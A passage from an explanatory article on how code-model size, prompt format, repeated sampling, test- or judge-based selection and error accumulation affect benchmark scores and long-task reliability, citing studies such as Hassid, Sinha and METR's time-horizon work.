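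A better explanation is the way they asked for the missing line. Code models built for autocomplete learn special markers that show where the beginning, the end and the gap are. To treat all 29 models alike, Thangarajah and colleagues instead described the task in a chat message and asked for only the missing code. Other researchers have tested the Qwen2.5-Coder family in different ways:

| Test of single missing lines | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
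|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompt (Thangarajah) | about 12 | 64.7 | 54.0 | – | 64.8 |
| Chat prompt (Ahmad) | – | – | 53.3 | 46.7 | 77.0 |
| Instruct models, markers (Chang) | 61.9 | – | 61.9 | 54.9 | 70.3 |
| Base models, markers (Chang) | 43.4 | – | 71.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| Base models, exact match (Qwen) | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| After practice at the task (Ahmad) | – | – | 91.6 | 91.7 | 94.8 |

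*From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) reports the results in the second and last rows. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares base models, which have had only general pre-training, with instruct models, which have also trained on requests and answers. The fifth row, from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), counts only lines identical to the original, while the other rows count any line that passes the tests.

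The base models improve with size, apart from a 0.3-point drop between the two largest in one row. The dips at 7 and 14 billion parameters appear only in instruct models without further training. When Ahmad and colleagues briefly trained their instruct models on about a million fill-in-the-middle examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.7% to 91.7% and the dip disappeared. The models were already capable of writing the line but hadn't been trained enough to give it in the required form.

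Chang and colleagues looked at 50 failures from each model they examined. Unnecessary code was the main fault in 10% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's failures and 48% of its instruct version's. An assistant that answers requests often has reason to write a complete function, but in autocomplete it has to stop after one line because the rest of the function is already there.

Which of the two models scores higher may depend on the prompt. With a chat prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model outscored the 7-billion-parameter model, 64.7% to 54.0%. With the special markers, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% in Thangarajah and colleagues' experiments, while the 7-billion-parameter instruct model scored 61.9% in Chang and colleagues'. This second comparison is only rough because the set-ups differed, and it doesn't explain why the 3-billion-parameter model does so well with the chat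 prompt.

The limit of 50 tokens per answer is a less likely cause. A model that begins with an explanation or repeats the surrounding function could reach the limit before completing the missing lines, which average 8 to 12 tokens. But Ahmad and colleagues describe no such limit, and their 7-billion-parameter model did equally badly, at 53.3%.

The tie between the 3- and 32-billion-parameter models also depends on the prompt. Using their own chat prompt, Ahmad and colleagues measured a score of 77.0% for the larger model, 12 points higher than in the 29-model comparison. Adding one worked example to the prompt lowered the smaller model's score to 56.8%, partly because the model often copied the example's indentation. Adding four examples raised the larger model's score by 3.8 points.

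### Was the 80-billion-parameter model trained for the wrong job?

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder-Next's low score to a lack of fill-in-the-middle training. But the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes such training in two formats. One puts the special markers inside a chat message, and the other has the model write an edit that specifies which text to replace and its replacement. The edit format worked better, and the team provides a program that converts these edits into ordinary autocomplete suggestions.

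The 29-model comparison used a plain chat prompt, which matches neither format. The score of 41.1% may therefore reflect the unfamiliar prompt as much as the model's training for agent work. Testing the model in one of those formats would show how much of the gap remains.

The difference in computation is also smaller than the total parameter counts suggest. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, about as many as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so it is a poor example of a model doing much more computation and giving a worse answer.

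### The tie broke on harder gaps

Thangarajah and colleagues also used SAFIM, a benchmark that removes larger or more difficult pieces from contest programs and other code. The missing piece may be a block of an algorithm, a condition that controls a loop or branch, or a call to a library function. The table shows some of their results for the models with 3, 32 and 480 billion parameters.

| Missing piece | 3 billion | 32 billion | 480 billion |
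|---|---|---|---|
| Python block | 23.1% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Python condition | 0.7% | 15.3% | 46.1% |
| Python library call | 26.0% | 58.6% | 67.4% |
| Java block | 18.9% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| C++ block | 9.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% |

The two smaller models had tied on single lines, but on Python blocks the larger of the two led by 9.6 points, more than four standard errors. Across three languages and three kinds of gap, it won eight of the nine comparisons. The smaller model led only on Java blocks, by 0.9 points, which is small enough to be chance. The 480-billion-parameter model won all nine, but it belongs to a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason.

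These scores still reflect both programming ability and the ability to give an answer in the right form. A model that can write 23% of the missing blocks can presumably write more than 0.7% of the missing conditions. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter instruct model completed no Python conditions without a program to clean up its answers. After fill-in-the-middle training, it completed 30.1% without the program.

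Their results also suggest that practice can reduce the advantage of size. With cleaned-up answers, the 32-billion-parameter model's average lead over the 7-billion-parameter one on SAFIM's Python tasks shrank from 16.7 points to 3.8. Chang and colleagues, however, tested base models of the same two sizes with the special markers in four programming languages, and found that the larger one led by nearly 22 points. Both results favour the larger model on harder gaps, but by very different margins.

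### How common is inverse scaling in code?

The clearest case in writing code comes from the DeepSeek-Coder family. These are the scores that Chang and colleagues report for it on SAFIM and on BigCodeBench, where models complete a function from its description:

| Test | Version | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFIM | Base | 47.5% | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| SAFIM | Instruct | 26.8% | 23.6% | 11.0% |
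| BigCodeBench | Instruct | 28.3% | 41.1% | 49.4% |

As the instruct models grew, they became worse at filling gaps and better at completing whole functions. The largest base model solved 9,744 SAFIM problems that its instruct version failed, while the instruct version solved only 238 that the base model failed. The decline in gap-filling as the models grew meets the definition of inverse scaling. Training for a different task seems to have caused it, and the effect seems to have increased with model size. The researchers sampled failures from both versions of the 6.7-billion-parameter model and found unnecessary code in 10% of the base version's and 58% of the instruct version's.

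Instruction training doesn't always have this effect. The Qwen2.5-Coder instruct models still improved with size on SAFIM, from 40.2% to 57.4%, although three of the four scored below their base versions. Chang and colleagues also instruction-trained the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves, using public collections of about 75,000 and 110,000 examples. Its average score on three fill-in-the-middle tests fell only slightly, from 66.1 to about 64.6.

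True inverse scaling appears to be rare in ordinary code writing. The Inverse Scaling Prize drew 99 entries from people looking for it, but only 11 won a prize, and no entry met the standard for the larger prizes. None of the winning tasks involves writing a program. On short Python tasks, Hasan and colleagues also found no case where a larger model did worse than a smaller one in the same family.

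The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives scores for six base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in eight programming languages. Moving up one size raised the score in 35 of 40 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. The largest drop was in Java, from 53.2% at 7 billion parameters to 46.8% at 14 billion, but the 32-billion-parameter model reached 70.9%. The average over the eight languages rose at every step.

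Isolated drops like these are easy to mistake for inverse scaling when a comparison includes only two model sizes. In the same report, StarCoder2 scores 60.2% on MBPP with 3 billion parameters and 54.4% with 7 billion. Those two results alone would suggest that scores on short Python tasks fall as the model grows, but the 15-billion-parameter version scored 66.2%.

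## Several attempts by a small model against one by a large model

Most of the comparisons so far gave every model the same number of attempts. But a small model takes less compute to run, so a fixed budget allows more attempts. Hassid and colleagues asked whether that budget is better used for one program from a large model or for several from a small one, with some way of picking one that works.

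The study measured how many arithmetic operations an attempt took with each of the four Code Llama models, and how long it ran on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The table gives both figures relative to the smallest model.

| Code Llama model | Operations per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| 34 billion | 5.08 | 7.58 |
| 70 billion | 10.41 | 14.19 |

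One attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model takes as many operations as ten by the 7-billion model or five by the 13-billion model. It takes as long as fourteen attempts by the 7-billion model or eight by the 13-billion model. The operation count assumes that the hardware is always fully busy. Time is a more realistic measure, but the time figures apply only to the machine used.

The score is an adapted form of pass@k:

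pass@budget f = pass@k, where k is the largest number of attempts that costs no more than f

With a budget of 21 units of operations, for example, the largest model is scored on pass@2 and the smallest on pass@21.

### What the extra attempts achieved

On HumanEval and MBPP, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models beat the two larger ones at every compute budget. They led by 5 to 15 points at small budgets, up to about the compute needed for three attempts by the largest model. The newer Llama 3 models gave a similar result on HumanEval. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 54.4% of the problems in four attempts, while the 70-billion-parameter version solved 47.3% in one attempt, which took more than twice as much compute as the smaller model's four.

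Hassid and colleagues also used APPS, a set of 5,000 harder Python problems at introductory, interview and competition levels. The next table compares three of the models when each can use as many operations as the largest model uses for one attempt, and for sixteen. The scores for the two smaller models are estimates interpolated from the published results, which cover only certain numbers of attempts.

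| Problems solved (%) | 7B, 10 attempts | 13B, 5 attempts | 70B, 1 attempt | 7B, 166 attempts | 13B, 85 attempts | 70B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 62 | 60 | 47 | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| MBPP | 67 | 65 | 57 | 86 | 85 | 84 |
| APPS introductory | 19 | 25 | 23 | 41 | 50 | 53 |
| APPS interview | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| APPS competition | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 12 | 11 |

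On APPS, the 13-billion-parameter model did best at the smaller budget, and the 7-billion one fell well behind at the larger budget. Hassid and colleagues conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model is the best choice at almost all budgets. The results support this more strongly when the budget is measured in time than in operations. At the larger operation budget in the table, the 70-billion-parameter model leads on introductory and interview problems. If it and the 13-billion model get equal time instead, the 13-billion model can make 134 attempts rather than 85. It then matches the 70-billion model on introductory and interview problems and leads by about three points on competition problems.

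A short calculation shows why the smallest model did so well on easy problems and so badly on hard ones. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10. With ten attempts, the small model needs a p of only about 6% to match a large model that solves the problem 47% of the time in one attempt. When the large model's chance is very low, the small model needs about a tenth of that chance. On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 0.1% per attempt and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 1.7%, about seventeen times as many, so ten attempts were too few. Hassid and colleagues suggest that problems of a given difficulty may require a model of some minimum size.

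The large model could have scored slightly higher on its single attempt, because the scores above come from picking tokens partly at random. A model usually does best on one attempt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. But several attempts by a smaller model still did as well as or better than one greedy attempt by the larger models on HumanEval and MBPP, as did several attempts by the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS.

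### Why ten attempts are worth less than they seem

Suppose a model solves each problem in half of a benchmark on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 30%. Ten attempts solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, so its pass@10 is about 50%. If the model had a 30% chance on every problem instead, its pass@1 would be the same, but its pass@10 would be 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%.

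Real benchmarks lie between these two cases. The smallest Code Llama model solved 28.2% of HumanEval in one attempt. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have solved 99.5% in sixteen attempts, but it solved 68.7%. Many of the extra attempts went to problems it had already solved, and others to problems it almost never solved.

This means pass@1 can't show how much a model will gain from more attempts. Two models that both have a pass@1 of 30% could reach 97% and 50% after ten attempts. The gain also depends on how much a model's programs vary, since writing the same wrong program ten times is no better than writing it once.

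### Tests as a way to choose

All the results above depend on a reliable way to pick the right program. In pass@k, the tests used to grade the model are also used to choose its answer. A programmer with ten programs and no tests has to read them to find a correct one, and there may not be one.

Tests are easy to supply for short, self-contained tasks because the description determines what the function should return for each input, and the function can run on its own. For the earlier example, finding the longest run of one repeated character, a programmer could write a dozen tests in a few minutes, and a computer could check every candidate against them in under a second. Contest problems usually come with a few worked examples that can serve as tests.

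Open-ended work is harder to test. A request to make a web page easier to use has no single correct output. Testing a change to a payment system may require a database and a stand-in for the bank. The person asking often hasn't decided what the software should do in unusual cases, and would have to decide before writing the tests. Autocomplete suggestions are also hard to test, because they appear while the program is unfinished and may not run.

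Weak tests do more harm when a model has many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose a small model writes a correct program 5% of the time, one wrong program in ten passes the tests, and the user takes the first program that passes.

| Ten attempts at each problem | Perfect tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where some program passes | 40% | 79% |
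| Problems where the chosen program is correct | 40% | 27% |

A benchmark with these weak tests would report a pass@10 of 79%, almost three times the share of problems for which the user gets a correct program. With unlimited attempts, the reported score would approach 100%, but the true share would never exceed 34%. The score would be much less inflated for a model that writes a correct program half the time, because 91% of its passing programs would be correct. Weak tests therefore favour the small model in these comparisons, because it makes many poor attempts.

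While preparing the experiments for *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) checked the 230 Java tasks in CoderEval, a benchmark built from functions in open-source projects. In nine tasks, a function with no body passed all the tests. In another 17, returning a placeholder such as zero was enough. In 20 more, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. The researchers removed all of these, along with a few tasks whose results changed from one run to the next.

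### Choosing by probability

Without tests, a simple way to choose is to pick the program that a model rates as most probable. Hassid and colleagues generated 2,000 programs for each HumanEval and MBPP problem with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. They then ranked each problem's programs by the average log probability that a model assigned to the tokens in each program, and repeated the ranking with each of the four Code Llama sizes. Ranking a finished program is much faster than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

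When the smallest model ranked its own programs, its top choice was better than its greedy answer, and larger models picked even better ones when they did the ranking. But at equal running time, the small model's top-ranked program was consistently worse than one greedy answer from a larger model. Adding a model trained to verify programs made no difference, but that model normally relies partly on the results of running the code, which this experiment did not allow.

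Probability is a poor substitute for tests because it measures how typical a program looks, and a common mistake can look more typical than an unusual but correct solution. In the earlier experiment with swapped function names, for example, every model gave the wrong program the higher probability.

### Small models as judges

Crupi and colleagues trained small models to judge whether code is correct. Five small generators each wrote ten Java programs per task for 722 tasks, and the researchers ran these programs against the tests to label them correct or incorrect. They trained the judges on 19,484 of the labelled programs and set aside 145 tasks for the final comparison. A judge reads a description and a candidate program, without running the code, and gives a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1.

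Each verdict and its confidence are combined into a score that ranks the programs. A program judged correct with a confidence of 0.9 gets a score of 0.9, and one judged incorrect with a confidence of 0.7 gets 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. The highest-scoring program becomes the answer.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, still accepted about 13% of the wrong programs after training. In a sample of these programs, the most common fault was an error in the algorithm. The judge's verdicts agreed with the tests about as well as those of GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model without the special training. A judge with this error rate would be a risky replacement for tests, but to choose among ten programs it only has to rank a correct one first.

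The next table compares the ways of choosing which program the user receives. Each figure is the percentage of the 145 tasks for which the chosen program was correct, averaged over ten runs.

| Small generator | One attempt | Ten, ranked by probability | Ten, ranked by judge | Larger model of the family, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 32.6 | 33.6 | 44.7 | 42.9 (33B) |
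| OpenCoder 1.5B | 36.2 | 40.1 | 47.3 | 42.4 (8B) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 36.1 | 39.7 | 52.1 | 48.7 (32B) |
| Phi-4 mini 4B | 20.0 | 22.1 | 40.6 | 31.6 (15B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 54.3 (27B) |

Selecting programs with the judge worked better than ranking them by probability in every model family. With the judge, the small OpenCoder, Qwen and Phi models did better than the larger models in their families by a statistically significant margin. The difference for DeepSeek-Coder was not significant, and the large Gemma model did clearly better than the small one. Crupi and colleagues noticed that the small Gemma model tended to write the same program repeatedly, which left the judge little to choose from. The two Gemma models also differ in more than size, because the larger was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion.

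Two features of the experiment favour the small models. All the generators sampled tokens with high randomness, which gives a judge more varied attempts to choose from but tends to make a single attempt worse. The judges were also trained on tasks from the same benchmarks, while the large models were not. The significance tests may overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat ten runs on each of 145 tasks as 1,450 independent results.

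The budgets were also unequal. Judging a program takes roughly as much computation as writing it if the judge and the generator are the same size, because both process the description and the code. By that estimate, one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about as much computation as writing and judging five programs with the 3-billion-parameter one. With five candidates, the small generator and judge scored 49.5%, compared with 48.7% for the large model, practically a tie. By the same estimate, small and large models also nearly tie in the DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder families, while the large model leads by about five points in Phi-4 and nine in Gemma. So at equal computation, a trained judge can help a small model match a large one in some families, but the small models' clear wins in the table required extra computation.

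The small models compare better on hardware price. Crupi and colleagues estimate that a generator and a judge can run on two consumer graphics cards costing about $600 in total, while each of the three largest models needs a processor costing about $17,500. The user waits longer, though. On a single card costing about $1,000, the Qwen pair took 19.7 seconds to write and judge ten programs, while the large model took 6.7 seconds to write one on its more expensive processor.

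When tests can check only part of what matters, a judge can assess the rest. Ramesh and Huang (2026) combined the two in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*. They discarded candidates that failed any of a few strict checks, then ranked the rest by a blend of softer scores. On a benchmark that tests whether code is secure as well as correct, this method raised the security score by up to 28 points. The gain was largest where the first attempt was often bad. Where the first attempt was already good, selection made almost no difference or did slight harm, presumably because it sometimes replaced a good program with a worse one.

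### Contest problems and newer models

Ficek and colleagues trained the Nemotron models for programming contests, and these models allow a similar comparison with newer models than Code Llama. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, the small model earned 361 points with its first ten programs per problem, while the large model earned about 304 with a single attempt at each.

The small model has about an eighteenth as many active parameters as the large one, so those ten programs probably took less computation than the large model's one, a little over half as much if all the answers were equally long. The small model passed the gold-medal mark after five rounds of feedback, which required fifty programs per problem and, by the same estimate, nearly three times the computation of one large attempt.

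The contest's official grader chose among the attempts, so this result also reflects nearly perfect selection. The small model had also had much more contest training than the large one. Still, the result is good evidence that repeated attempts can help on hard problems too, if the small model has been trained well enough to solve them occasionally.

In *GVS5H*, a project on GitHub, slee-persis reports that five Qwen3.8-27B models match Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model from Anthropic, on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench. They reportedly do so for a fifth of the price or on a single graphics processor. If that price covers all five models, each one costs about 4% as much as Claude Fable 5. A single processor is plausible because five copies of one model can share stored parameters, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

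The result's usefulness to a programmer depends on how one answer is chosen from the five models. If the choice relies on the benchmark's hidden tests, the result compares five attempts with one, and nobody could repeat it on a new problem without such tests. If the choice relies only on the examples printed in the problem, or on agreement among the five models, a programmer could use the same method at work. The headline comparison doesn't show which method was used, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with a stated selection rule.

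### More attempts or more thought?

A developer can also use the extra computation on a single, longer attempt, for example by having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer, sometimes over several rounds. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared two of the best-known methods of this kind, Self-Refine and Reflexion, with repeated sampling using the same number of tokens, on models of 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Neither method beat repeated sampling in any of four settings, and they did significantly worse in six of the comparisons. Small models are poor judges of their own work, which may be why rewriting helped so little. At 7 billion parameters, one of the gaps shrank to about two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

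That study is about reasoning in general, and its result may not carry over to code. When the answer is a number, a user can generate many answers and take the most common one. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so a vote between programs has to run them all on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. This requires inputs but not the correct outputs, so it takes less work than writing tests. It fails when most of the programs make the same mistake, because their matching wrong outputs win the vote.

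Code also allows better feedback than a model's opinion of its own work. The Nemotron models, for example, received a grader's scores after each round. Reasoning before the first answer, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model finding faults in a finished program. Twist and colleagues found that it can help a great deal on contest problems but often adds nothing on short functions. If tests are available, spending the same tokens on several direct attempts is therefore probably better for short functions. The choice is less clear for contest problems, because a model that almost never finds the algorithm without reasoning will gain little from trying again.

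## Longer tasks: how small differences in reliability add up

Extra attempts help a small model most when the task is short. A longer task gives any model more chances to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything after it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how far a model can get before making such a mistake.

Their calculation rests on two simplifying assumptions. A model has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and it never repairs an error. Its chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to 50%:

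p^H = 0.5, so H = ln 0.5 / ln p

For an 80% horizon, 0.8 replaces 0.5. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the failure rate doubles the number of steps.

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Expected score on 164 one-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | 147.6 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 162.4 |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 163.2 |
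| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 163.8 |

A model that gets 99.5% of steps right can complete tasks twice as long as one that gets 99% right, but a benchmark the size of HumanEval could hardly separate the two. Their expected scores differ by less than one problem, and the less reliable model would tie or win about 43% of the time.

The same arithmetic limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a small model gets 99% of steps right, a large one gets 99.9%, and a perfect test identifies any successful attempt.

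| Steps in the task | Small model, one attempt | Large model, one attempt | Attempts the small model needs to match the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 2 |
| 69 | 50% | 93% | 4 |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 12 |
| 693 | 0.1% | 50% | 734 |

In the Code Llama experiments, ten attempts by the smallest model took about as many operations as one by the largest. At that ratio, the small model in this example would need fewer operations than the large one for a 69-step task and slightly more for a 200-step task. It would be hopeless for a 693-step task.

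### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning, to test whether size alone improves reliability. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs a hundred common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

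They ran 100 of these sequences on each of seven models, without letting the models reason before answering. Four were Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and three were Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 27 billion. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within each family, the larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Differences in knowledge can't explain this, because the prompt supplied everything the models needed to know.

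Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the end of turn 15 without an error. If its success rate were the same on every turn, that rate would be at most 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks, the models did both almost perfectly. The errors came from having to keep a running total while also looking up numbers.

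Some of the small models' disadvantage may come from formatting, because they broke the required answer format more often and Sinha and colleagues counted this as an error. Qwen3-8B, for instance, tried to write out the whole addition in the space meant for the answer. Only about a tenth of the replies across the models had such faults, so they are unlikely to explain the whole effect of size.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have several internal routes to the same result, which would cancel out some of its mistakes. To imitate this, they had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answer each turn many times and took the most common answer. This barely increased the number of turns the model could handle and didn't make it as reliable as a larger model.

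Larger models also had longer horizons when they reasoned before answering. Sinha and colleagues tested this with ten words per turn, to make each turn harder. They did not fit a scaling law to these results because each family had only three or four sizes.

### When a model's own mistakes cause more mistakes

The formula assumes a constant success rate, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the turns went on. The drop was not just due to wrong totals carrying over, because Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

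The growing length of the conversation might have made the models less accurate, or their earlier errors might have made new ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate these possible causes, they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

Both causes contributed. Even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone had some effect. This effect was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and larger models did not avoid this drop. The largest were, if anything, more sensitive to their own errors.

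Self-conditioning probably happens for the same reason that the Codex models wrote worse code after a buggy prompt. Text full of errors usually continues with more of them, and in self-conditioning the earlier errors are the model's own.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also deletes the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they work out each turn afresh. In support of the second explanation, models that didn't reason also improved when they could see only the most recent turns. Hiding older turns works for a running total, where only the last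 total matters, but a coding assistant may need to remember a decision from an hour ago.

Prompting a model to reason or to check itself worked less well. Earlier errors still made Gemma 3 models more likely to err again, even when the record included step-by-step reasoning. Asking them to recheck the total on every turn helped at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The same request barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

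The problem seems to extend beyond sums, and reasoning may not always fix it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. Errors in the new answers tended to have the same structure as those in the failed attempts. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check removed the effect completely. An agent fixing its own broken program is closer to this situation than to the running total, because its failed attempt was at the same problem it is still trying to solve.

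Being good at a problem only partly protects a model from the effects of earlier wrong answers in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two such answers. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.13, so its normal accuracy on a puzzle was a poor predictor of its accuracy after the errors. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

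*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that self-conditioning gets stronger as models grow, even within a single response. That study was about factual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about code. Larger models could still have longer horizons, because a model that rarely makes a first mistake can complete many steps even if it recovers badly when it does make one.

Training a model to recover from its mistakes is difficult. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into worked reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. The models improved little, even on simple tasks, and often repeated an error they had just caught, because the artificial errors differed too much from the models' own. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own attempts,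 which may be why it helped the Qwen3 models.

### Time horizons on software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and runs each AI model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The model usually finishes much faster than the human.

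METR counts work toward a task's length only if it can't easily be split up. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a mistake in one problem doesn't affect the others. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried.

The horizon has grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities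 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The individual time horizons are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks METR had at the time. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon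 2.3 times too long or too short.

METR's trend tracks the best models by release date. Newer models differ from older ones in training data, reinforcement learning and tools, as well as any change in size, so the trend isn't evidence about model size. The running-total experiment isolates size much better, but its task is far less realistic.

Time horizons are also shorter when nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tasks included designing new tests for AI models, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

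In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's chart to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI. But the 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. An 80% standard is also hard to meet on messy work. If more than a fifth of the requests at some length are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can reach 80% at that length.

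### Where the formula fails

METR's results show that failures on real tasks are far from independent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, all six runs would agree on fewer than one task in ten. Many failures must therefore come from particular obstacles that the model can't get past. More attempts don't help with those, so the number of attempts in the earlier example could be too low for some tasks and needlessly high for others.

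Difficulty also does not rise evenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An extra half-hour of human work may be routine typing, which adds little risk of failure for a model.

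The assumption that a model never repairs its errors is the least realistic one for programming. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right, and tests let it find and repair nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, so the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. A model that made a tenth as many errors and never repaired any would have the same horizon. Good tests during a task can therefore help a small model as much as a large gain in reliability would, provided the model can fix the errors they find. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

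Keeping a running total is also unlike normal programming, because one line of Python, `total = sum(values[word] for word in words)`, does it without error for any number of words. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary for long real-world work but doesn't guarantee it. They also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimated that it resembled what happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They judged this by hand from notes about each failure, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

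Much newer models still struggle with chains of steps on work closer to programming. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step scenes as on short ones. It declined much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Claude Fable 5.1 also held up better with a coding tool than without one. Performance on long tasks therefore depends partly on the software around the model, which a comparison of parameter counts leaves out.

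### Small gains that double the length of a task

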